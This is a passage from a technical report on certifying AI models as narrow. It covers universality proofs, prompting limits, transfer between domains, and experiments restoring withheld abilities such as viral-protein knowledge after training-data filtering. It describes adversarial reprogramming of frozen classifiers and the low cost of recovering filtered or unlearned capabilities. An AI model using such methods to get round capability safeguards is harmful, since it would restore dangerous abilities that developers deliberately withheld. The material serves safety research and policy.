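These "low-rank" changes are large. If the frozen network has L layers and the target has K, the adapters contain L × 2D × (DK/L) = 2D²K numbers, twice as many as the target's weight matrices. For a transformer, R = D/2 makes each adapter as large as the matrix it modifies. With an embedding size of 4,096, the theorem uses rank 2,048, whereas engineers commonly use ranks below 100.

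In both proofs, the change contains at least about as many numbers as the part of the target it has to reproduce. The engineer is in effect writing a new network into the space the old one provides. Both proofs also work when the old weights are random, so they give no reason to think that a driving model is a better starting point for a general model than a network with random weights.

### Prompts and prefixes

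Prompting a language model does not change its weights. An ordinary prompt is text, which the model converts into vectors, one for each token. Engineers can also feed in vectors of their choice directly, called a soft prompt, or add such vectors at every layer, called prefix-tuning.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that prefix-tuning a single attention head can approximate any continuous function. An attention head is the part of a transformer that compares positions in the input and mixes information between them. In their construction, the inputs lie on a sphere, and each prefix vector holds a location on the sphere and the target function's value there. The head compares the input with all the locations and outputs an average of the stored values, weighted heavily towards those from the nearest locations. More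 locations and sharper weighting reduce the error. For functions of whole sequences, they use a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to sequence length.

The bound on the prefix length in Petrov's thesis grows like (1/ε)^(10 + 14m + 4m²), where ε is the error and m is the dimension of the sphere, which must be at least 8. At m = 8 the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 6 × 10^113. This is an upper limit, and the prefix actually needed may be much shorter. But Petrov also says that the construction needs a "highly specific pretrained model", which is unlikely to arise from training on real data.

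Other proofs also start from a network designed for the purpose. The transformer in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) stores a long list of functions, and each prompt picks one. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt. These results show that promptable networks exist, but not that a protein model is one.

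Hsu and Lai (2026) showed in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that no special design is needed. They proved that a one-layer transformer with random weights can, with probability 1, approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions if it receives the right soft prompt. In that sense, they write, "pretraining is optional". An engineer builds the prompt from n samples of the target function, and the error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−2α/(2α+d)), where d is the dimension of the inputs and α, which is at most 1, measures smoothness. With α = 1, halving the bound takes 64 times as many samples when d = 10 and about 2 × 10^15 times as many when d = 100.

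An engineer who writes such a prompt must already have the target's values at n points. The prompt would therefore have to contain the general ability, and the engineer would still need a source for it.

Text prompts are weaker because there are only finitely many of any given length. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 15,600 bits, or two kilobytes, so prompts of that length can't select among more behaviours than two kilobytes can encode. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved a limit of this sort: for some sets of questions, no transformer has a reasonably short text prompt for every possible set of answers. They also proved that deciding whether a working prompt exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. This is a worst-case result, and finding a useful prompt for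 a particular model may be easy.

Prefixes also have limits in trained models. Petrov trained a one-layer transformer to sort digits in ascending order. Retraining all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a prefix left it at 0%, because a prefix can't change how the layer divides its attention among the digits. A larger model had learned four tasks, including sorting in ascending order and adding one to each digit. With a prefix, it could do those two in combination with 93% accuracy, but it could count how often each digit occurs with only 1% accuracy. A LoRA adapter with the same number of parameters as a prefix reached 92% on counting.

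These were toy models, so the figures may not carry over to large ones. The figures fit the theory in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) that no prompt is enough for some target tasks, which require a change to the weights.

### Reprogramming an image classifier

The most direct evidence that an ordinary narrow network can do an unrelated job through its inputs comes from image recognition. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) used six pretrained ImageNet classifiers without changing their weights. They put each small picture from a new task in the middle of a larger image and trained the pixels of the surrounding frame, using the same frame for every picture. They also gave the old labels new meanings, so when the task was to count squares, "white shark"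 meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

The reprogrammed classifiers counted squares with 98% to nearly 100% accuracy, recognised handwritten digits with 95% to 98%, and classified CIFAR-10 images with 59% to 69%. The frame is the same for every picture, so the frozen weights alone had to distinguish one picture from another. Shuffling the pixels of the digits, which destroys any resemblance to a photograph, barely changed the accuracy.

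Elsayed and colleagues also tried the digit task on the same architectures with random weights. Five of the six reached only 10% to 45% accuracy, while the sixth reached 93%. Training on photographs therefore seems to have made the networks easier to reuse, which no universality theorem can establish. But the random networks may have done badly for a simple reason, such as poorly scaled starting weights. The researchers couldn't tell whether no good frame existed for these networks or whether the search had failed to find one.

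Putting a frame around a picture cannot reprogram a linear model. The model's output is v·x + u·p, where x is the picture, p is the frame, and v and u are weights. Changing p shifts the output by a constant but doesn't change how the model treats x. A certifier could therefore prove from the weights alone that no frame will reprogram such a model, but few useful models are linear.

*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) describes later experiments in which researchers reused ImageNet networks to classify DNA sequences and the sentiment of sentences. All of these tasks still have a short list of possible answers, and being able to do them is far from general ability.

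### Language models with a memory

Computer scientists use "universal" in another sense, for a machine that can run any program. Schuurmans (2023) proved in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that an existing language model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, becomes universal in this sense when connected to an external memory. Without the memory, a deterministic model that reads inputs of limited length is only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states.

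A small program fetches a prompt from memory, fills in some stored values and sends it to the model. It then scans the reply for instructions such as "set this variable to 1", carries them out and fetches the next prompt. Without changing the model's weights, Schuurmans wrote prompts that make this loop imitate a known universal Turing machine. That machine has 15 states and two symbols, so he had to check the model's replies to no more than 30 different prompts. A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), proves that a language model can do without the external memory if it can go on writing and rereading its own output indefinitely.

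Universality in this sense has little to do with the generality that matters to a treaty, since an ordinary laptop has it too. At each step the model only looks up what to write and where to go next, which a table with 30 rows could do as well. To act as a general AI, the machine would also need a program for general AI, and nobody can get that from the lookup table. Running such a program this way would be extremely slow, because every elementary step takes a call to a model with 540 billion parameters. The result also usually depends on a memory outside the network, so it applies to a deployed system, and a certificate for that system could forbid such a memory.

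### From existence to cost

The definition of narrowness already implied that every large enough network is potentially general if the modification budget is unlimited. With a finite budget, narrowness depends on how hard the network is to convert. The theorems mostly don't address this difficulty, and suitable weights can exist without any known method of finding them. Giannou and colleagues note that their theorems involve no training, and Zeng and Lee set aside both optimisation and generalisation.

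The existence proofs still matter. If a general setting exists and only the weakness of today's search methods keeps people from reaching it, a better training algorithm could make a certificate false without any change to the certified file. A certificate should therefore have an expiry date unless it rests on a proof that no such setting exists, since better algorithms would not make that proof out of date.

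The argument also applies to an untrained random network, so it is useless for comparing models. It can't show that training on street scenes made the driving model more dangerous, because the same theorems hold for a network that has had no training. A law that restricted every potentially general network would also restrict any sufficiently large file of random numbers and the software that generates them. Sets of weights differ in how much they save someone compared with the scratch baseline, which can be determined only by measurement.

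### The capacity ceiling

A model's size still limits how much it can memorise, however much it is trained. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on random data, which has no patterns to learn. If a model predicts such data better than chance, it must have memorised some of it. As they added data, the total amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models.

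A network with 100 million parameters could therefore memorise about 360 million bits, or 45 megabytes. Its file would take up 200 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, from experiments with made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits in an experiment modelled on that of Morris and colleagues.

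| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity of 100 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random data | 3.6 | 45 MB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, made-up facts | 2 | 25 MB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.78 | 9.8 MB |

The spread suggests that the figure depends on the architecture and the training method. A cautious certifier would use the highest estimate, or even the full 200 megabytes, which is the most information a file of that size can hold.

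Even that ceiling rules some things out. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites another estimate, by Lu and colleagues, that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters, 10,000 times as many as the example network has. A certifier could therefore truthfully state that no training will make this network know everything in Wikidata unless someone adds parameters.

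The ceiling helps much less against a specific danger, since a one-megabyte manual would take up about 2% of the 45 megabytes. Also, no one knows how many bits general reasoning requires, as opposed to general knowledge, and a small model that reasons well could look up facts with a search tool.

Capacity also limits what a small modification can add. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports about 2 bits per adapter parameter in a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters would hold about 2.5 megabytes of new information. The estimate is a lower bound, partly because the training runs were short. But at 16 bits per parameter, the adapter couldn't hold more than 20 megabytes.

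This restriction would be useful for a model that really lacks an ability, but it is nearly worthless for the radiology assistant, because undoing the training that restricts its answers may take very few bits.

### Restricted vocabularies and output formats

A restricted vocabulary does not guarantee that a model is narrow, even if no one replaces any of its layers. A protein model reads and writes only amino acids, but the 20 standard amino acids form 400 ordered pairs, more than enough to represent the 256 possible values of a byte. Anyone can therefore write any computer file as a string of amino acids. A protein model can't answer a question written in this code because it has never learned what the strings mean.

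Restricted outputs are similar. A classifier with 1,000 labels can convey about 10 bits per run, and one with a list of 20 X-ray findings about 4. Repeated runs can spell out a longer message if the network computes the right label each time and someone outside it assigns the labels new meanings, as Elsayed and colleagues did with their sharks and ostriches. Text inputs make reprogramming harder, because an attacker can't add a frame of arbitrary numbers to a sentence. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) gets around this with a learned transformation of the words or characters themselves.

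Replacing the layers is usually simpler. An input layer for 50,000 word fragments in a network of width 768 has 38.4 million weights. That would be a large addition to a network of 100 million parameters, and a certifier who allows it must raise the capacity ceiling to match. In a network of 70 billion parameters with width 8,192, an input layer for the same fragments would add only 0.6%. The format limits a network of that size only if the certificate's conditions prohibit new layers and somebody can enforce them.

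New layers are not always enough, however. When Frankle and colleagues trained the output layer of their random ImageNet network together with the normalisation layers, top-five accuracy rose from 32% to as much as 57%, so the fixed output layer had been limiting accuracy. Training the output layer alone gave only 2.7%, because it needed useful features from the rest of the network, and the random weights did not supply them without adjustment. Pretrained weights may do much better. In *Pretrained transformers as universal computation engines*, Lu, Grover and colleagues (2021) reused the middle of a language model on other types of data. How much a narrow model's inner layers would contribute to a general model depends on what they learned in training.

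## Transfer across domains: what pretrained representations carry over

A trained network often learns a new task faster than a network with random weights, even when the new data looks nothing like the old. Researchers call this saving transfer, and it determines how far C, the cost of converting a narrow model into a general one, falls below S, the cost of training a general model from scratch. If a driving model offers no transfer to language, a thief who wants a chatbot gains nothing by starting from its weights instead of random ones.

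Most measurements of transfer start with a broad model and end with a narrow one, because companies usually build products that way. A certifier needs to know what happens when a narrow model is trained to be broader. Results in one direction are weak evidence about the other, and the narrow-to-broad experiments have produced conflicting findings.

### How reusable features arise

Training reduces a network's error on one task, but doing that task well often requires intermediate steps that are useful for others. For example, a model that learns to continue strings of brackets such as ([{}]) has to look back for the last bracket that is still open to predict which closing bracket comes next. A language model needs a similar operation to look back past "cabinet" to "keys" and choose "are" over "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". The two kinds of data share no vocabulary, but an attention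 head that has learned to look back this way could be useful for both.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a model on brackets and identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting them. They then trained the whole model on English and switched off the other half. With only the bracket heads on, the model predicted English much better than it did with a random half of its heads switched off. The intact model did better still, so the other heads had also learned something useful.

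The benefit of pretraining seems to depend on how the weights are arranged, not just on early training bringing them to a convenient size. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models trained first on the output of simple algorithms. Training on brackets raised accuracy at retrieving one of 30 stored items from 10% to 98%. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, sharply reduced accuracy on the paper's test tasks. Shuffling the symbols in the training sequences also removed the benefit.

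Researchers measure transfer in two main ways. One is to freeze most of the pretrained weights, train a few small parts, and test how well the network performs, which shows what the pretrained weights can do unchanged. The other is to train all the weights and measure how much less data or compute the network needs than one that started from random weights. A certifier needs the second measurement, because someone who has the weights has no reason to keep any of them frozen.

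### A frozen language model on images and proteins

In the best-known experiment with frozen weights, Lu and colleagues (2021) used the 12-layer version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They froze its attention layers, which move information between positions in the input, and its feedforward layers, which process each position separately. They trained only the numbers that encode position, the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers, and new input and output layers. For one image task, they trained about 107,000 of 124 million parameters, or 0.086%.

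None of the seven tasks involved ordinary language. In bit memory, the model saw five strings of 1,000 bits and had to restore one of them from a copy with about half its bits hidden. In bit XOR, it compared two five-bit strings bit by bit. In ListOps, it computed the result of nested operations such as "the maximum of 4, 3 and the minimum of 2 and 3". It also classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), did a harder version of CIFAR-10 in which it read grey images one pixel at a time, and predicted which of 1,195 folds a protein has.

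| Task | Frozen, pretrained on language | Frozen, random weights | Trained in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100% | 75.8% | 100% |
| Bit XOR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ListOps | 38.4% | 34.3% | 38% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2% | 61.7% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel | 38.6% | 36.1% | 42% |
| Protein folds | 12.7% | 9.3% | 9% |

The frozen language model roughly matched full training and beat frozen random weights on every task except XOR, where both were perfect. Lu and colleagues suggested that language training had produced layers suited to computation in general. However, their comparison with full training was loose. Several of the full-training results came from other publications or from three-layer models, which were used because a 12-layer model was hard to train on such small datasets.

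Part of the advantage over random weights also came from the scale of the pretrained weights. When Lu and colleagues drew random weights with the same average and spread as GPT-2's in each layer, accuracy rose to 100% on bit memory and 97.2% on digits, but fell to 56.5% on CIFAR-10.

Narrower pretraining gave less consistent results. A frozen transformer pretrained on photographs reached 72.5% on CIFAR-10, better than the language model, but only 7.5% on protein folds, worse than a transformer with random weights. One pretrained on the bit-memory task scored 7.8% on protein folds.

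Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks and found that the comparison with full training depended on the learning rate, the size of each training step. Lu and colleagues had used 0.001 for every task but one. That was just below the rate at which full training broke down, so they were comparing the frozen model with a badly trained one. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and ran each setting three times. They also fixed an error in the shared code that had cut ListOps problems short and dropped their closing brackets.

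| Task | Frozen, random | Frozen, pretrained | Fully trained from random | Fully trained from pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 38.9% | 46.1% | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 66.3% | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel | 44.2% | 54.7% | 62.0% | 67.8% |

With a well-chosen learning rate, full training beat the frozen models on all four tasks. But the frozen pretrained model beat the frozen randomly initialized one every time, so language training had made the weights more useful for images and arithmetic.

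The last two columns are the relevant ones for a certificate because they compare GPT-2's weights with random ones when every weight can change. Language pretraining raised accuracy by nearly six percentage points on the pixel-by-pixel images and by a fraction of a point on digits, with no clear effect on the other two tasks. On every task except ListOps, it also reduced the number of training steps needed to reach the frozen model's accuracy. Language pretraining therefore does transfer to very different kinds of data, but much more weakly than the 2021 headline suggested.

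### The transfer scaling law

Accuracy scores don't tell a certifier how much data an attacker would save. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured that directly. At OpenAI, they trained transformers of many sizes to write Python, a programming language. Some models saw only Python, and others learned first from English text. They then worked out how much more Python a model trained from scratch would have needed to do as well as a pretrained one of the same size. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

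D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

- D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters.
- N is the number of parameters in the model, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position.
- D_T is the "effective data transferred", the extra Python that the model trained from scratch would have needed.
- k, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. For English to Python, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

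For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives D_T ≈ 19,000 × (300,000)^0.18 × (40,000,000)^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 140 million characters. Learning English first was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the model saw. Hernandez and colleagues read a multiple of about 1,000 off their measured curves for the same case, so the formula is only accurate to within a factor of about two here.

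The multiplier shrinks quickly as the amount of Python grows. With 30 million characters instead of 300,000, the formula gives a multiplier of about 11. A model ten times larger gets about 2.4 times as much transfer from its pretraining. Transfer also depends on the pretraining data. When half of that data was code in other programming languages, the constants became k = 210,000 and α = 0.096, and the 40-million-parameter model's transfer rose to about 550 million characters.

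English text from the web contains some Python, which might have explained the whole effect. To check, Hernandez and colleagues added Python equal to 0.3% of the text, about as much as would have accounted for their larger models' performance before fine-tuning. If the Python already in the text had been responsible, the effective amount of Python should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, so they concluded that most of the benefit came from the English.

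The law covers only transformers trained to predict the next token, with Python as the target domain, and only when the Python data is less than a tenth of the amount beyond which more would stop helping. Hernandez and colleagues did not know whether transfer between other pairs of domains would follow a power law at all.

Later studies changed both the law's form and its constants. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fitted a formula with a "transfer gap", the error that remains however long pretraining continues. Under that formula, pretraining alone is not enough for some new tasks, and only data from the task itself can close the gap. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applied the original law to models of heart signals. Pretraining saved data on all six tasks, but the exponent for model size was negative on every one, so larger models saved relatively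 less. A certifier therefore can't use the β = 0.38 from English and Python to predict how the benefit of pretraining would grow with size in a protein model.

### When the old weights get in the way

Pretraining can also hurt performance. Hernandez and colleagues found that when Python data was plentiful, small models pretrained on English ended up worse at Python than models trained from scratch. The gap remained even with 10 or 100 times as much data as would normally be enough. They called this "ossification" and noted that better tuning might have fixed it.

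*ATLAS* (2025) compares, at equal compute, two-billion-parameter models trained for a single language from either random weights or a multilingual checkpoint. The models that started from the checkpoint were ahead at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the crossover comes between about 1.7 × 10^21 and 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

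The size of a head start therefore depends on how good the final model has to be. The same weights might help in building a mediocre general assistant but not an excellent one. A certificate that compares C with S has to compare them at a stated level of ability, and a certifier who tests only one level could be wrong about others.

Other work suggests that long training makes networks harder to adapt. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that too much pretraining on general web data can worsen later fine-tuning results. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that language models gradually lose the ability to learn from new data, and that making them larger delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. As the models lost this ability, they accumulated barely active units and attention heads that no longer did anything useful,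 and their weights grew larger.

Resistance to retraining is a weak basis for certifying a heavily trained model as narrow, because an attacker can reset the resistant parts to random values and keep the rest. In one test by Jiang and colleagues, keeping only the pretrained attention layers and resetting everything else gave accuracy 80 percentage points higher than keeping the whole model. If the modification set M includes only ordinary fine-tuning, a certifier could badly overestimate how hard the model is to convert.

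### Transfer in one direction says little about the other

English helps a model learn Python, but Python may not help it equally with English. ATLAS includes transfer scores for pairs of languages trained together, some measured directly and the rest estimated. Across all pairs, the benefit of language A to language B had almost no correlation with the benefit of B to A (r = −0.11). Closely related languages such as French and Spanish helped each other about equally, while Chinese and Farsi did not.

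*Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that transfer between types of medical scan is also asymmetric, and uses this to decide how much of each type to train on. With a budget of 50,000, a plan that accounted for transfer had 44% lower error than one that used the same per-type estimates but assumed no transfer.

The large savings from English to Python, or from many languages to one, are therefore poor evidence about a driving model, but good evidence about the radiology assistant, which is already a broad model and would only need its broader behavior restored.

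### Training on narrow data and then on language

In *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020), Papadimitriou and Jurafsky ran one of the early experiments on transfer in the direction a certifier needs. They trained LSTMs, older networks that read a sequence one item at a time, on piano music, Java code, brackets or a human language. Then they froze everything except the word embeddings, retrained those on Spanish and measured perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words, so lower is better.

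| First training data | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words with realistic frequencies | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested brackets | 171 |
| Paired symbols that don't nest | 170 |
| Java code, without comments | 139 |
| Turkish | 118 |
| English | 85 |
| Spanish | 52 |

Pretraining on music halved the perplexity compared with pretraining on random text, even though music has no words and the music data had only 23 million tokens against 100 million. Nesting made no difference, so the models probably benefited from learning to link one item to another rather than from learning hierarchy. But every human language that Papadimitriou and Jurafsky tried worked better than any of the other data.

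This shows that training on narrow data can give a network structure that is useful for language. It doesn't measure how much less language training the network would then need, because the network stayed frozen and was compared with one trained on random words.

Newer studies train the whole network and measure the benefit in training tokens. They usually call the short first stage "pre-pretraining". Hu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 30 million tokens of brackets in which different pairs may cross, then on English web text. The model needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to match one trained on 1.63 billion tokens of English alone, or 33% fewer.

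In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested the same brackets on models with up to seven billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of ordinary training. In nine of the 12 combinations of data and model size they tested up to three billion parameters, average benchmark scores rose by at least 0.6 points, with a mean gain of 1.6 points. Models trained for the same number of extra steps on ordinary text barely improved, so the brackets themselves seem to have caused the gains.

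| Study | First-stage data | Largest model | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Brackets | 1 billion parameters | 33% fewer tokens |
| Jiang and colleagues | Simple algorithms, such as sorting or removing duplicates | 1.3 billion | 45% less data for English, 33% for code, 14% for mathematics |
| *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* | Cellular automata | 3 billion | Same perplexity up to 1.6 times sooner |
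| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Brackets | 7 billion | At least 21 billion tokens, at 3 billion parameters |

If savings of this size carried over to large models, they could bring some prohibited training runs below MIRI's Strict Threshold. That would not by itself make narrow weights dangerous to leave unsecured. Anyone can generate brackets with a short program, and training a billion-parameter model on 30 million tokens of them takes about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP, or six minutes on one H100 at half its peak speed. Stealing the weights would save only those six minutes, so a warm-up like this lowers the scratch baseline S for everybody and barely changes the gap between S and C. A narrow model would endanger the certificate only if it contained something that is useful for general ability and takes a lot of compute to learn.

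### How reliable the savings are

*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) repeated the bracket experiment in six European languages, with three random seeds for each setting. The smallest models were tested on 48 combinations of language, brackets and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Brackets helped on all three seeds in 20 combinations, hurt on all three in six, and gave mixed results in the other 22. English did best, with gains on all three seeds in seven of its eight combinations. Hu and colleagues' billion-parameter result is therefore weak evidence, because it comes from a single training run.

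The starting weights also matter. Stern and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a model with 400 million parameters was warmed up on cellular automata. Perplexity improved by 5.4%, less than the 8.6% that the original paper reports for its best model of that size. They then changed only the spread of the random numbers used to initialize the word embeddings. This improved the model without warm-up by 9.0%, more than the automata had, and the models with and without warm-up became indistinguishable. With well-chosen starting weights, the only benefit of the automata that remained was the head start they gave with very little text.

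Rothermel and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in 2021, when pretraining looked good because the alternative was badly set up. It might also affect the results of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who used one initialisation scheme throughout and ran most settings only once. But they used much larger models than Stern and colleagues, whose biggest had 881 million parameters, and mainly measured benchmark scores rather than prediction error. Both papers may be right about what they measured. For a certifier, the reported savings from these warm-ups are best treated as between zero and about half.

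Researchers also disagree about whether anything learned in the warm-up survives. Stern and colleagues found that their models got worse at predicting the first-stage data as soon as training switched to English. A model might lose its skill with brackets but keep the habit of looking back, which would fit the attention-head experiment by Hu and colleagues. But Stern and colleagues found the same forgetting with computer code, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, and they take this as a sign that English training gradually overwrites what the model learned. Mixing a little of the synthetic data into every batch prevented the forgetting but did not reliably improve the models' English.

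The abilities that carry over seem fairly elementary. In the experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues, benchmark scores improved only after warm-ups that made models better at retrieving something from far back in the text. Better grammar did not consistently go with better scores.

It is less clear which layers carry the transferred benefit. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* and *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026), which used music, both trace most of it to the attention layers. Jiang and colleagues found the same for computer code, but found the feedforward layers more important for English. A developer who wanted to certify a model after wiping its transferable parts would not know which layers to wipe.

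These experiments also differ from real narrow products in how the first-stage data was chosen. Their designers picked data they expected to help with language, and *PRECOCIAL* (2026) goes further by searching automatically for programs that generate the most helpful data. A company that trains a protein model chooses its data for other reasons. Data chosen without regard to language can easily fail to help with it. Hu and colleagues found that random strings, and strings that repeat their first half, made a model worse at English.

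The other difference is that commercial narrow models train for far longer than a few minutes on one chip, so they have more to carry over but may also be harder to retrain. When Hu and colleagues extended the bracket stage beyond its best length, the models got worse at English. Veitsman and colleagues found that training small models on proteins helped with language about as much as training on random numbers did, which also suggests limits to transfer. But nobody can safely extrapolate from either result to a large commercial system.

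### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Mathematics is a more worrying narrow domain than music or brackets because so much other reasoning depends on similar skills. Developers often train models on it by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. If this training also improved planning or programming, a model certified as narrowly mathematical could be a good starting point for building a general model.

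The transfer law doesn't answer this question, because Hernandez and colleagues measured only next-token training and explicitly left reinforcement learning for later. The closest result in the warm-up experiments is about the reverse question, whether abstract training helps with mathematics. A model with 1.6 billion parameters that trained first on cellular automata solved 37.9% of a set of school mathematics problems within 32 attempts, compared with 36.6% without that training. On a broader set of reasoning tasks, it reached 36.5% within four attempts, compared with 25.9%. Those models had also trained on ordinary text or mathematical web pages and then on the benchmarks' own training questions, so the gains are not evidence about reinforcement learning.

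A certifier would also have to separate the effect of training on mathematics from that of earlier training. A broad language model rewarded for correct proofs is still broad, much like the radiology assistant, though it is better at mathematics. To learn whether training on mathematics alone leads to wider ability, researchers would have to start with a model that had seen almost nothing else.

### Whether networks converge on the same representations

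Some researchers think that large networks learn similar internal encodings whatever they train on, because the data all comes from the same world. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that models trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, are converging on similar representations. The cellular-automata paper cites this as a hint that the models learn a common structure. If the idea held for narrow models too, a driving model's encoding of a street might already resemble a general model's, and C would be low.

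The transfer results fit poorly with the strong version of this claim. Transfer depends on direction, and a frozen image model did worse than random weights at recognising protein folds. If every network were approaching one shared representation, one would expect transfer to be fairly symmetric and useful almost everywhere.

Networks trained on very different data do seem to converge on some basic operations, such as matching an item with an earlier one, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that their simple algorithms may teach mechanisms that work for any kind of data. But a network can learn such operations from brackets in minutes, so starting with them doesn't save much training. Convergence would threaten a certificate of narrowness only if it extended to knowledge that takes a great deal of compute to acquire.

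Two models can also represent a set of pictures and captions similarly while one of them still needs 10^23 FLOP of training before it can hold a conversation. Measures of similarity might help a certifier decide which narrow models to examine first, but they cannot replace a measurement of C.

### The missing conversion test

None of these experiments converts a capable narrow model into a general one and compares the resources needed with those for training from scratch. Hu, Jiang, Yamaguchi, Stern and their colleagues all start with models that can do nothing useful. GPT-2 and the multilingual checkpoint in ATLAS were capable but already broad. In 2021, Hernandez and colleagues listed transfer to a much more general target among the future work that most excited them. A certificate for a driving or protein model would need that work.

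Such a test could begin with a large protein model. Researchers would give it new input and output layers for text and train it until it reached a fixed score on a broad set of tasks. They would train a second network of the same architecture from random weights to the same score, and record the compute and data that each one used. The past mistakes in this field suggest some further requirements:

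- Both networks need equally careful tuning of learning rates and starting weights, or the baseline will look too expensive.
- The network that starts from random weights should be allowed a cheap warm-up on brackets or something similar, since an attacker could use one.
- Each setting needs several random seeds.
- The conversion should include versions that reset some of the old layers and keep others.
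- The researchers should compare costs at several levels of ability, because a head start can disappear as the target rises.

The test would be expensive at full size because its baseline requires the training run that a treaty might forbid. Researchers could run it on smaller models and extrapolate, but the heart-signal and Python studies found opposite effects of model size. A certifier who relied on small models would need to show which pattern the model being certified follows.

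## Restoring withheld abilities: what recovery experiments measure

Nobody has run that conversion test yet, but researchers have run a smaller version of it many times. They take a model that lacks some ability, fine-tune it on the missing material, and record how much compute and data it needs to catch up with a comparable model that never lacked the ability. That amount is the closest existing measurement of narrowness under modification.

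Most of these researchers want developers to be able to publish model weights without helping anyone make a weapon, so the withheld ability is usually a dangerous one or a harmless stand-in for it. A developer can filter the training data so the model never learns the ability, train the finished model to forget it (unlearning), or train the model so that later fine-tuning makes little progress (tamper-resistant training). Filtering has generally resisted recovery best, but in the most detailed study of it, recovery still cost less than 80 dollars.

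### Filtering a protein model's training data

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on nearly 50 million protein sequences. At each size, they trained one model on the whole collection and others without its viral proteins, which made up 0.9% of the collection. The broadest filter removed 4.8% in total because it also excluded non-viral sequences that resembled viral ones. Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens, roughly one per amino acid, so the filtered models had as much training as the unfiltered ones.

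In the basic test, the researchers hid one amino acid at a time in a new sequence and measured the model's error, in nats, in predicting it from the rest. An extra 0.173 nats makes the prediction as uncertain as a choice among 19% more equally likely options. Another test measured the correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements of their effects, with 1 being a perfect match.

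| Parameters | Extra error on viral proteins after filtering (nats) | Change in correlation on viral mutations | Compute to recover sequence prediction (exaFLOPs) | Compute to recover mutation ranking (exaFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
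| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The middle columns are for models trained without viral sequences, and the recovery columns are for models trained with the broadest filter. An exaFLOP is 10^18 operations. Filtering changed the prediction error on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size, so its effect was quite selective.

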